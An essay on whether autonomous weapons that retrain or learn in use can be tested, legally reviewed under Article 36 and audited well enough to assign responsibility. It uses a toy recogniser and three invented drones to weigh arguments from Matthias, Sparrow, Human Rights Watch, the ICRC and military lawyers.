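# Can weapons that learn from use be tested and audited well enough for legal accountability?

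## Weapons that learn from use and what legal accountability asks of them

A learning weapon is a weapon system whose software changes its decision rules because of data gathered in the weapon's own use. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Those long in service mostly run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. An air-defence gun, for example, may fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed on a certain path, and it will apply that rule until an engineer rewrites it. With machine learning, engineers write a procedure that derives the rule from examples. The procedure can run again whenever new examples arrive, including footage the weapon itself has filmed over a battlefield.

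International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. A state that buys a weapon must first check whether its forces can use it within those rules. After an unlawful strike, an investigator must establish what happened and who is responsible. Both tasks are much harder when the weapon has changed since it was tested.

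### From camera image to decision

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers. The recogniser, which is the trained model, is a very long formula that turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of object it covers. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often millions of them even in a model small enough for a drone. A separate, much simpler rule turns the score into an action. For instance, the rule might be to treat an object as a target if its score for "armoured vehicle" is above 0.8.

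A toy recogniser with three inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the early stages of the formula have already boiled the image down to x₁ (how far the object seems to run on tracks), x₂ (how far it has a line like a gun barrel) and x₃ (how far it stands under trees). The score is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2.5, w₃ = 0.2 and b = −3, a tank in the open (1, 1, 0) scores 0.82 and a tank under trees (1, 1, 1) scores 0.85, so both count as targets. A tracked tractor parked under the same trees with its loader arm raised (1, 0.3, 1) scores 0.49, so the drone leaves it alone.

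Training adjusts the weights. It takes an image with a label y (1 for an armoured vehicle, 0 for anything else), computes the score p, and shifts each weight a little in proportion to the error: wᵢ becomes wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ, where η is a small step size. Over thousands of images, the scores move towards the labels. People have to supply those labels, which is slow work. *Strength in swarms*, the British Army's account of a 2026 experiment in which allied forces shared training data, quotes a drone pilot from the Irish Guards who had been entering pictures of battlefield items and called it "a mammoth task".

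Suppose the system then learns from new footage of a front where the enemy hides nearly all its armour in tree lines and, for simplicity, that only the third weight changes, from 0.2 to 1.7. The score for the tank under trees improves to 0.96, and the tank in the open stays at 0.82, but the tractor rises from 0.49 to 0.81 and becomes a target. Nobody wrote a rule about trees, and a test made up only of tanks would have shown an improvement. An engineer could spot the problem by looking at three weights, but not by reading through millions, most of which correspond to nothing a person could name.

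### Three drones and a farm vehicle

The example used from here on is invented. An army flies a small attack drone that recognises armoured vehicles, bombs them and returns to base. The drone comes in three types that look alike from the outside.

Drone A carries a frozen version, meaning a trained model whose parameters cannot change after release, so the same image always yields the same score. Drone A can still be unsafe, because if its training images contained few tractors, it may mistake tractors for tanks for as long as it is in use. Snow or a new style of camouflage can also cause errors even though the parameters stay the same.

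Drone B is an example of retraining between uses. Every week analysts collect the footage from past missions, label it, train a new recogniser on it and load it onto every Drone B. The recogniser stays fixed during each flight. After a year there have been fifty-two versions, and somebody could in principle have tested, numbered and stored each one.

Drone C learns in use, meaning that it changes its own rules while operating. (Engineers also call this online or in situ learning.) The army's 500 Drone Cs leave the factory identical, but after an afternoon over different stretches of ground, each has a different recogniser. An analyst labels the frames that show a tank when Drone B is trained, but nobody does this for a Drone C in the air, so its software needs a substitute for those labels, perhaps its own most confident scores or the sight of ammunition burning after a strike. If the substitute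 is wrong, the update moves the weights in the wrong direction.

Suppose one of these drones destroys a farm vehicle. The type of drone heavily affects what anyone could have known beforehand and what anyone can find out afterwards. Whether the drone was autonomous matters less than one might expect, since a Drone A could attack with no operator involved and a Drone C could wait for a human to confirm every target.

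### What is public about weapons in service

Machine learning is no longer unusual in weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) finds it in a growing number of deployed systems, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, and platforms that help staff choose targets in real time. This does not establish whether any of those systems resembles Drone C.

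The closest public example to Drone C is a trial that Australia, Britain and the United States held at Upavon Airfield in England in April 2023, under their AUKUS defence partnership. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) claims several world firsts for the trial, including live retraining of models in flight "at the edge", meaning on or close to the machine rather than in a distant data centre. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* describes a mixed swarm that detected and tracked military targets, with vehicles retrained in flight as the mission changed. According to the defence publisher Janes (2023), the teams altered the models in flight to add new targets, and the exercise included the Challenger 2 tank and the Warrior armoured vehicle.

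So the technical step that Drone C needs has at least been demonstrated publicly. But the demonstration was a surveillance trial and does not show that any armed force has put such a weapon into service. "Retrained in flight" could also mean that engineers on the ground prepare the new model and send it up by radio, which would make the system a Drone B with very fast updates.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a weapon in service that changes its own target recogniser while operating. However, Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that armed forces are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* covers a partnership between two companies, Scaleout and AI Verse, which hope to keep improving counter-drone and surveillance models in the field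 through federated learning. The headline overstates the announcement, which only states an aim. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which merges them, so sensitive footage need not leave the site. A drone that uses this technique is Drone B if an engineer tests the merged model before any drone receives it, and Drone C if each drone starts using its local changes at once.

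The absence of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that none exists. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep quiet about how their weapons adapt, and someone watching a drone strike a vehicle cannot tell whether the drone's model weights changed during the flight.

Retraining on battlefield data is much better documented, above all in Ukraine. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that would let allies train their software on Ukrainian combat data. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the data include drone footage and combat statistics. The platform existed by March, when The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quoted Fedorov on millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights and reported that the datasets update constantly.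 One stated purpose is to build models that can guide a drone to its target without a pilot.

Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the firm Enabled Intelligence will use that footage to train models for drones. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the Ukrainian training platform Avengers AI Labs opened to British companies in September. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 British firms may train models on the frames, and the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system.

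All of this concerns what goes into training. It makes something like Drone B very likely, since constantly updating the data would have little point if nobody trained on the updates. There is little public information about deployment, including how many days pass between versions on a given drone, who signs the release, whether anyone first tests the new version on the cases the old one got right, and whether the drone records which version it flew with. These would be the important facts for the owner of the farm vehicle.

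### Testing, verification and validation, legal review, audit

Four kinds of checking come up throughout the subject, and people often run them together.

Testing means operating the system, or a simulation of it, under known conditions and recording how often it does the right thing. A tester might show Drone A's recogniser 1,000 pictures of farm vehicles and count how many score above 0.8. The count holds for the version tested and for operating conditions like those of the test. Operating conditions are the places, targets, weather, enemy actions and other circumstances for which engineers tested and approved the system.

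Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the system's real use. Suppose the specification requires a drone to find 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight. A drone that finds 96 per cent passes verification. But it should fail validation if the army plans to fly it over farmland in harvest season and the specification doesn't mention tractors, which the drone might mistake for armoured vehicles.

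Legal review is a state's assessment of whether its forces can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine, when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to these reviews, interprets this to mean that reviewers must consider a weapon's intended use as well as its design, because a weapon that is lawful in one use may be unlawful in another. They must consider normal or expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. If a weapon is lawful only within limits, they should attach conditions to its approval, such as "not within two kilometres of a working farm" for Drone A. The guide also calls for review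 of weapons that are modified after passing an earlier review. Whether weekly retraining, or a shift of weights in mid-flight, is a material change of that sort is disputed.

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the explicit or implicit aim. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA mixtures, adopts this definition. The target may be a single model or the whole arrangement of machines and people around it. In the farm vehicle case, it could be one recogniser or the army's entire routine for labelling, training and releasing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* also warns that audits do not always produce accountability. An audit must be part of a process in which somebody faces consequences or must act on the findings.

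Auditors and courts both depend on an audit trail, a stored record of versions, data, inputs, outputs and human actions that lets them reconstruct an event. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says, for example, that if a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documents. It acknowledges that the systems needed for this will raise costs and take significant work.

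### War algorithms and the evidence that accountability needs

*War-Algorithm Accountability* (Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh, 2016), a report by three Harvard Law School scholars that much of the later legal discussion still draws on, defines a war algorithm as one that is written in computer code, is "effectuated through a constructed system", and can do work connected with armed conflict. A constructed system is, roughly, anything people have built that can carry out what the code computes. The definition covers the recogniser in each of the three drones. It also intentionally covers software that routes supply trucks or helps guard detainees. States had been arguing for years about what an autonomous weapon system is, and Lewis suggests in *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian workers, that attention to the technical ingredients might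 help people identify what can be regulated. However, the definition is too broad to distinguish the old air-defence gun, with its hand-written rule, from Drone C.

PILAC, the Harvard programme behind the report, also singles out algorithms capable of "self-learning", whose choices people may find hard to anticipate or unpack. It says these seem to challenge four concepts on which the law of armed conflict rests: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. The report's hedge, "seem to", is fair because the claim is based on legal reasoning and not on experiments. "Self-learning" is also too broad a term, because it could describe a model that learned everything before release or one that is still learning, and these challenge the four concepts quite differently.

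Attribution, the link between an act and a person or state, changes least from drone to drone. Whichever type hit the farm vehicle, the same army owned it and one of its soldiers launched it. Control, the power to direct or stop the drone, changes more. The people in charge of Drone A choose the version and where to use it. With Drone C, they still choose where to use it, but they control the version only through whatever limits on learning the engineers managed to build in.

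Foreseeability depends on what somebody could have expected. A test of Drone A on tractors would have given an error rate that still applied on the day of the strike, provided the conditions matched. A test of Drone C before delivery would have measured a version of its recogniser that may no longer exist anywhere. The commander could foresee that the drones would change, but it is much harder to foresee how this drone would score this tractor. Drone A has some of the same problem, because even a frozen recogniser can score an unfamiliar image in a way its makers did not expect.

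The three types probably differ most in reconstructability, the ability to establish afterwards how a result came about. An investigator can feed the stored image into Drone A's stored version and obtain the same 0.81. The same is possible for Drone B if somebody kept every weekly version and logged which one flew. That condition is harder to meet where front-line units and small workshops alter weapons themselves. This concern has reached lawyers. According to the project page of Lewis and colleagues, the ICRC convened an expert exchange in Kyiv in April 2026 on legal review where development, deployment and modification are decentralised. For Drone C, the investigator needs either the parameters as they stood at the moment of the strike or a complete record of every frame and every update since the factory, replayed in order.

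What the investigator must prove depends on who is being held accountable and for what. *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh, 2016), a short companion to the report, refers to holding "someone or some entity answerable" for the design, development or use of a war algorithm. The report sets out three ways of doing so.

State responsibility is the duty of a state to answer for its breaches of international law. PILAC breaks the inquiry into steps: the content of the rule, the breach, its attribution to the state, any excuse, and the remedy. The evidence is mostly about the event and the organisation, such as what the vehicle was, who was flying the drone and what precautions the armed forces took. In a framework for cyber operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes proof of whose system acted, proof of who deployed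 it and proof of who commanded the deployment, and stresses that establishing one does not establish another. For the farm vehicle, the first would call for wreckage, serial numbers and traces of code, the second for launch records, and the third for orders. None of these requires explaining why the recogniser scored the tractor at 0.81. The explanation may matter for the question of precautions, where an army that had seen the same mistake in the previous week's footage would be in a worse position than one that had not.

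PILAC uses the term "scrutiny governance" for wider forms of monitoring and regulation that do not depend on anyone later being held liable: independent monitors, codes of conduct, self-regulation among engineers, and software designed so that outsiders can audit it. Monitors need more evidence than a court examining a single strike. To tell whether Drone B's mistakes became more common after a given week's version, they need the records of all its flights, including the thousands on which nothing went wrong. They also need those records while the weapon is still in use, and from a state willing to hand them over. PILAC was not hopeful that states would cooperate. It cites the failure of the parties to the Geneva Conventions in 2015 to agree even on a new forum for discussing compliance, and observes that both state responsibility and criminal conviction are rare in practice, with or without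 learning software.

Individual criminal responsibility is the narrowest of the three and requires the most proof. The prosecutor must show that a particular person committed a crime, which for most war crimes includes proving the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. The evidence therefore has to show what that person knew at the time. It would consist of test reports the commander had read, warnings from the engineers, notes on what had changed in the latest version, and messages about earlier strikes on tractors. Such a file could exist for Drone A, and for Drone B if someone compiled it every week. For Drone C, nobody could have written a note about the recogniser as it stood at the moment of the strike, so the file would have to show what the commander knew in general about drones that change. PILAC doubts whether individual responsibility will continue to fit systems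 like this, and quotes the Nuremberg judgment that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". It also cites the researcher M.C. Elish on the opposite danger, that the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure to which many people contributed, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

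## The view that no one can fairly answer for a weapon that keeps learning

The best-known argument that learning machines can leave nobody to blame comes from *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Its examples are fairly harmless machines, such as a lift in an office tower that keeps learning how people move about the building. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average in the long run, but nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

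With ordinary machines, the operating manual usually settles who answers for what. It tells the operator how the machine will behave, and by switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for that behaviour. Matthias gives the example of a candle, whose manual is just common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on the maker. A lift that changes its own rules has no such manual. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

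1. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control because the maker has specified what the machine will do. If it departs from the specification, the maker answers instead.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to surroundings that the maker neither chose nor foresaw.
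4. The maker therefore cannot predict what it will do in a given case, and no specification can tell the operator.
5. Supervision often fails to restore control, because the machine works too fast for a person to follow or has information the person lacks.
6. So in some cases such a machine does harm and nobody had enough control to answer for it fairly.

Step 3 separates Drone C from the other two. Matthias regards every trained network as a black box, but once training is over, engineers can check it indirectly by showing it test images and watching what it does. If the system keeps learning in use, even this check is incomplete, because what it has stored keeps changing. If it learns by trial and error, its creator also has to let it make mistakes.

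Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer that cannot predict one long wait may well know how often long waits happen. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that a finding that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best does not guarantee against an error and so does not help to decide who is responsible. That seems too strict. Nobody can guarantee where an artillery shell will land, yet most people still expect the officer who fires into a town to answer for it. The argument is more convincing when applied to the error rate itself, since a rate measured before delivery may soon be out of date for a Drone C.

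Matthias did not want to ban such machines. He thought modern societies could not manage without them, so morality and law would have to adapt. Societies may indeed need them for traffic control or medical diagnosis. But an army that gives up weapons that learn in use still has Drone A and Drone B, so it is much easier to argue that armies should give them up.

### Programmer, commander, machine

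Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, did draw that conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same for that reason would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then asks who could be put on trial for the bombing.

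The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its decisions may reflect that experience more than its original program. Blaming the programmers for those decisions would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

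Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow allows that ordering the use of an autonomous weapon may be similar enough if "autonomous" only means that the weapon is sometimes unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

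The remaining candidate is the machine itself. People could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires an ability to suffer that others would take seriously. A machine with that ability would have moral claims of its own, as a soldier does, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. He objects that an agent stands between the commander and the death, and that this agent cannot answer for it. His objection is not to unreliability as such, since a child sent to assassinate someone may even be a more reliable weapon than a bomb dropped from a great height. He holds that fighting justly requires somebody who can answer for the death, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because relatives are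 entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow's argument fits Drone C less well than one might expect. The drone bombs a tractor because a formula returned 0.81 and the threshold was 0.8. Sparrow's troubling middle category is for systems with internal states that function as ends. He treats simpler systems as mere causes, for which the person who deployed them is responsible. Changing a few weights in flight does not obviously move a drone out of that simpler category. An opponent of Drone C could reply that nobody knows how far the recogniser has drifted, whereas a gunner knows roughly how far shells scatter. That is a good reply, but it is Matthias's argument about control and has little to do with whether the machine chooses.

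### Criminal and civil liability

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues for this view from existing law. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, whether or not they learn. It concedes that the state using such a weapon would be relatively easy to hold responsible. It focuses on individuals because punishing a person can deter others and shows victims that someone wronged them.

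A crime consists of an act and a mental element. A machine can carry out the act but cannot have the intent. The operator would usually have it only if he or she launched the weapon in order to commit a crime. The other route is command responsibility, the rule that superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or had reason to know about. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

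- The "subordinate" has committed no crime, since it has no mental element.
- The commander may have had no warning.
- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander may not have effective control, for instance when the radio link fails.

Learning makes the most difference to the second obstacle. Human Rights Watch asks, but doesn't answer, whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. With Drone A, it seems fairly clear that the commander would be on notice about all 500, because they carry the same recogniser and will make the same mistake with the same image. With Drone B, an engineer might say that this week's version has fixed the fault, and the commander would need a test result to know whether it had. With Drone C, a strike by one drone reveals less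 about the other 499, and even that drone may have changed by the next morning. Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability-free period" before anyone is on notice. A similar period could begin after every change to Drone C, although a commander who has heard that these drones drift has some warning of the general danger.

*Mind the Gap* discusses civil liability mostly under American law because it is unusually favorable to people who sue. Even so, the US government is largely immune from claims over policy choices, combat and events abroad, and its contractors share much of that immunity. A claimant who overcame that immunity would still have to prove a defect, and a civilian's death does not show that the weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war tolerates some civilian deaths. A fund could pay victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries, but Human Rights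 Watch objects that this would not condemn anyone for the harm.

Much of this would be true of any weapon. *Mind the Gap* itself cites the relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, who could not sue the United States after the USS Vincennes, a crewed warship, shot the airliner down. The immunity rules are a serious problem for victims of war, but they are weak evidence against weapons that learn. The difficulty of proving a software defect is better evidence, since a Drone C may no longer contain the version of the software that failed.

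Human Rights Watch concludes from the accountability gap that all fully autonomous weapons should be banned. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, told Vice that "if nobody could be accountable those weapons should be banned".

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC also wants a ban, but for a different reason. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, expressly leaves accountability aside and addresses whether a person who launches such a weapon can obey the law at all.

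Once activated, an autonomous weapon can strike without any further human decision, so the ICRC treats activation as the start of each attack. It says the user must judge at that moment whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, which requires knowing what will trigger a strike. With some machine learning, the weapon's functioning can change after the attack has begun, so it may use force in ways the user did not foresee. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which existing law already prohibits.

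This is probably the strongest argument against Drone C. It doesn't depend on whether machines make choices or on how criminal courts treat commanders. It also shows what is wrong with the launch even if the drone happens to hit a tank.

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. Its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes wording for a treaty. The treaty would ban any autonomous weapon unless its user can understand, predict and explain how it will function in normal or expected circumstances, above all what will trigger it, and can also predict and limit its effects.

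How much this would ban depends on the word "explain". Nobody can say why the millions of weights in Drone A gave a certain tractor a score of 0.81, but a tester can say how often it makes that mistake. The ban would cover nearly every trained recogniser if users must be able to explain single scores, but a thoroughly tested Drone A could pass if a well-founded error rate is enough. Elsewhere in the submission, the ICRC asks for predictions with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which suggests the looser reading. But in its 2025 position paper the ICRC doubts that commanders can direct complex swarms whose behaviour they know only as a spread of probabilities, and a tested recogniser is also known through probabilities. The broadest statement came in a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president in October 2023. According to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for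 restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), they described machine learning algorithms in general as "fundamentally unpredictable software", which would rule out Drone A too.

Governments have been less specific about learning, at least in the joint texts that the ICRC cites. In a draft circulated in 2021, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons noted that self-learning "could introduce a risk of unpredictability" and asked that legal reviewers fully understand the weapon. In 2022, 70 states jointly stressed the need for appropriate human control and judgement. A state could agree with both texts and still field Drone C if it believed its reviews and controls were good enough.

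### Which of the three drones the arguments reach

Matthias's argument is mainly about Drone C, but one of his examples, a program that finds lung cancer in microscope images, is more like Drone A because nothing in the example requires it to learn after release. The program is set up to raise false alarms so that it rarely misses a real cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot fairly answer for a false alarm if users know the program's limits. But somebody chose that balance of errors, and somebody decided to use the program knowing about it, so people seem to have had quite a lot of control.

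Human Rights Watch's argument covers all three drones if they attack alone and none of them if a human approves each target. The Red Cross recommendation is also limited to weapons that strike without human intervention. So neither covers a Drone C that waits for a soldier to press a button, even if its recogniser has changed a great deal and the box it shows the soldier is drawn around a tractor. Sparrow raises this problem with the example of a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the marking is wrong.

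Drone B is the hardest case for these writers because it does not learn in flight, so Matthias's third step does not apply to it. The ICRC holds that a state must carry out a new legal review whenever learning software changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, which could mean a review every week.

### Objections and replies

Soldiers are unpredictable too, and armies send them into battle even though training cannot guarantee how they will behave. Human Rights Watch replies that a soldier who commits a crime can stand trial for it, even if the commander had no warning. This reply holds for the massacre of prisoners but is weaker for the farm vehicle, because a pilot who honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank usually commits no crime and so does not go to prison either. A learning drone's errors will mostly resemble the pilot's mistake. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes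 leave no one to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such accidents. Whether Drone C would typically cause them is partly an empirical question, which public records cannot yet answer.

A second objection places the blame on the decision to deploy the weapon. Perhaps nobody could foresee that this drone would bomb this tractor, but somebody decided to release 500 learning drones over farmland at harvest time, and that decision may be culpable. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly looks to the military chain of command for the people responsible. Sparrow replies that the officer would still be blamed for choices the machine made. Human Rights Watch says that a criminal court would ask whether the launch itself showed an intention to attack indiscriminately, which is hard to prove, and that civil liability for negligence carries less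 condemnation. Matthias grants that a maker might answer for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the harm it later does.

The objection seems right about the officer who knew. That officer is morally to blame for taking a serious risk with other people's lives, whichever tractor the drone hit. The objection is less helpful where the officer had reassuring test reports or did not know that the learning function was on. A ban would simplify some of these cases, because a state would breach the treaty by fielding Drone C, whatever the drone went on to hit.

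The third objection is that a ban on learning in use would achieve little, because armies could retrain between uses and get much the same weapon a few days later. In reply, the ICRC can point to its requirement for new reviews. Human Rights Watch distrusts any partial limit, and gives cluster munitions as an example. Supporters used to defend them by describing a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces then used them widely in populated areas. The same worry applies to Drone A and Drone C, which look alike from the outside and might differ only in one software setting.

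It is also hard to decide which changes should be a concern. The ICRC is concerned about weapons that change after an attack has begun. These could include a Drone B that receives a new recogniser by radio on its way to the target, unless the user knew about the change and could foresee its effects. That could be so even if engineers had tested the recogniser that morning. A Drone C that saved up what it learned and applied the changes only after landing would stay the same throughout each attack but start the next one changed, without an engineer having checked it. Only the duty to review modified weapons would apply to Drone C, and someone would first have to notice that it had changed.

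## The view that repeated legal reviews can keep pace with learning

Many military lawyers think a state could lawfully use a weapon that keeps learning, though they accept that it is hard to predict. They start from the duty of legal review, which most states already have. If a weapon counts as new once it has changed enough, one that keeps changing needs repeated reviews. In Matthias's terms, each review would supply a new operating manual. But Drone C can change again between the review and the strike.

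### Why the reviewer has to think about tractors

Article 36 requires a legal review during "the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon", and all four activities come before the weapon is in service. The ICRC guide describes the aim as preventive, which means keeping some weapons out of the arsenal and restricting the use of others. The article prescribes no procedure, and no international body checks the results.

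For most weapons, the legal review is fairly narrow. A lawyer who reviews a rifle asks whether a treaty bans its ammunition, whether the bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular target. The lawyer doesn't ask whether a soldier will shoot a civilian with it, because the soldier and the commander choose the target. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) consider this too narrow for autonomous weapons and want reviews throughout a weapon's life.

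Their reason is that the software now does part of the soldier's job. Boulanin (2015) points out in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that a soldier decides what a rifle hits, but the lawful use of an automated weapon depends mainly on whether the weapon itself can work within targeting law. These rules govern each attack and include the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. So the reviewer of Drone A has to find out how often it mistakes tractors for tanks. The reviewer must also note that the drone does not estimate how many people are near a tank, so somebody has to judge before launch whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive.

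How good the drone must be is unsettled. McFarland and Assaad (2023) list several standards for human attackers in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, a paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* about weapons like Drone C. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while the rules of at least two armed forces require "reasonable certainty". Both standards describe a state of mind, which a score of 0.81 is not. Some of the commentators they cite want a machine to perform at least as well as a trained human operator. If trained pilots mistook 2 farm vehicles in 100 for tanks, for example, the drone could make no more than 2 such mistakes in 100. Drone A would need to pass that test once for given operating conditions, while Drone C would need to pass it again after every change.

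The most worked-out method for such a review comes from Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, he proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps. It takes each thing the software does that targeting law regulates and examines it separately. For the recogniser in Drone A, the reviewer would

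- identify the rule at stake, here the duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones;
- settle what standard of compliance that rule demands;
- describe where the army will fly the drone, such as over farmland at harvest time;
- obtain the technical and performance data;
- work out the legal risk in each setting;
- decide how much human control the drone needs;
- confirm which people are responsible;
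- note any remaining problems of reliability, predictability or explanation.

Testers would run the function through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and might find it lawful in one and unlawful in another. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions. If the engineers cannot show that a system is predictable enough, Buchan would have reviewers restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and refuse approval if none of these restrictions is sufficient.

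Copeland's method was designed for autonomous weapons in general, but it seems especially useful for weapons that change. If only Drone B's recogniser has changed, the reviewer can repeat the part about recognising targets without reviewing the warhead again. Copeland also divides the work into three stages: advice to designers, a decision before first use, and monitoring during service. A learning weapon strains the law most at the monitoring stage, because Article 36 doesn't mention it.

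### When a changed weapon counts as new

The case for repeating a legal review depends on what counts as a "new" weapon. The ICRC guide includes an existing weapon modified "in a way that alters its function", and any weapon that has passed a review but is "subsequently modified". Read literally, the second phrase would cover even cosmetic changes. Most writers look for a narrower definition. Boulanin refers to changes in design or use that might affect a weapon's capability and effect. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest borrowing a test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations. The test calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that have no effect on operations. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

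Buchan also asks whether the change is material. In his examples, software that guards a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers alter it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone that becomes smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. He concludes that states need not carry out the continuous reviews that the Australian guide and several scholars propose for AI weapons throughout their service. That conclusion is reasonable for Drone A, but it helps less than it seems to for Drone C, because somebody still has to watch the weapon continuously to know when a material change has happened.

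All these rules were developed for weapons that people modify. McFarland and Assaad see no obstacle to applying them to changes a weapon makes to itself, and they seem right. If an engineer had raised the toy recogniser's weight for trees from 0.2 to 1.7 by hand, the army's lawyers would want to know. The farmer is in the same danger if the software makes that change. The practical difference is that an engineer knows about the change and can tell the lawyers.

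A test of materiality also needs a fixed baseline, or it will miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the weight for trees rises by 0.3 in each of five updates. The tractor's score goes from 0.49 to 0.56, 0.63, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. No step adds more than about 0.07, and the first four leave the drone's decision about this tractor unchanged. An officer who compares each version only with the one before could honestly call every change minor. Only a comparison with the last version that lawyers approved would show how much the recogniser has changed.

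### A review before deployment or a review afterwards

On the simplest reading of Article 36, reviewers would have to settle everything before Drone C first flies. According to McFarland and Assaad, reviewers would need to anticipate everything the drone might meet that could cause it to change, how its learning software would respond, and whether the resulting behaviour would stay lawful. They think this may be technically impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

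Suppose Drone C updates itself once a minute and there are only ten kinds of scene it could learn from. After an hour there are 10⁶⁰ possible histories, too many for anyone to test. The order of the scenes matters because, under the training rule, each shift in the weights depends on the score the current weights produce. Many of these histories will lead to nearly the same recogniser, so engineers may be able to put limits on the result without testing every history, but they would have to prove that those limits hold.

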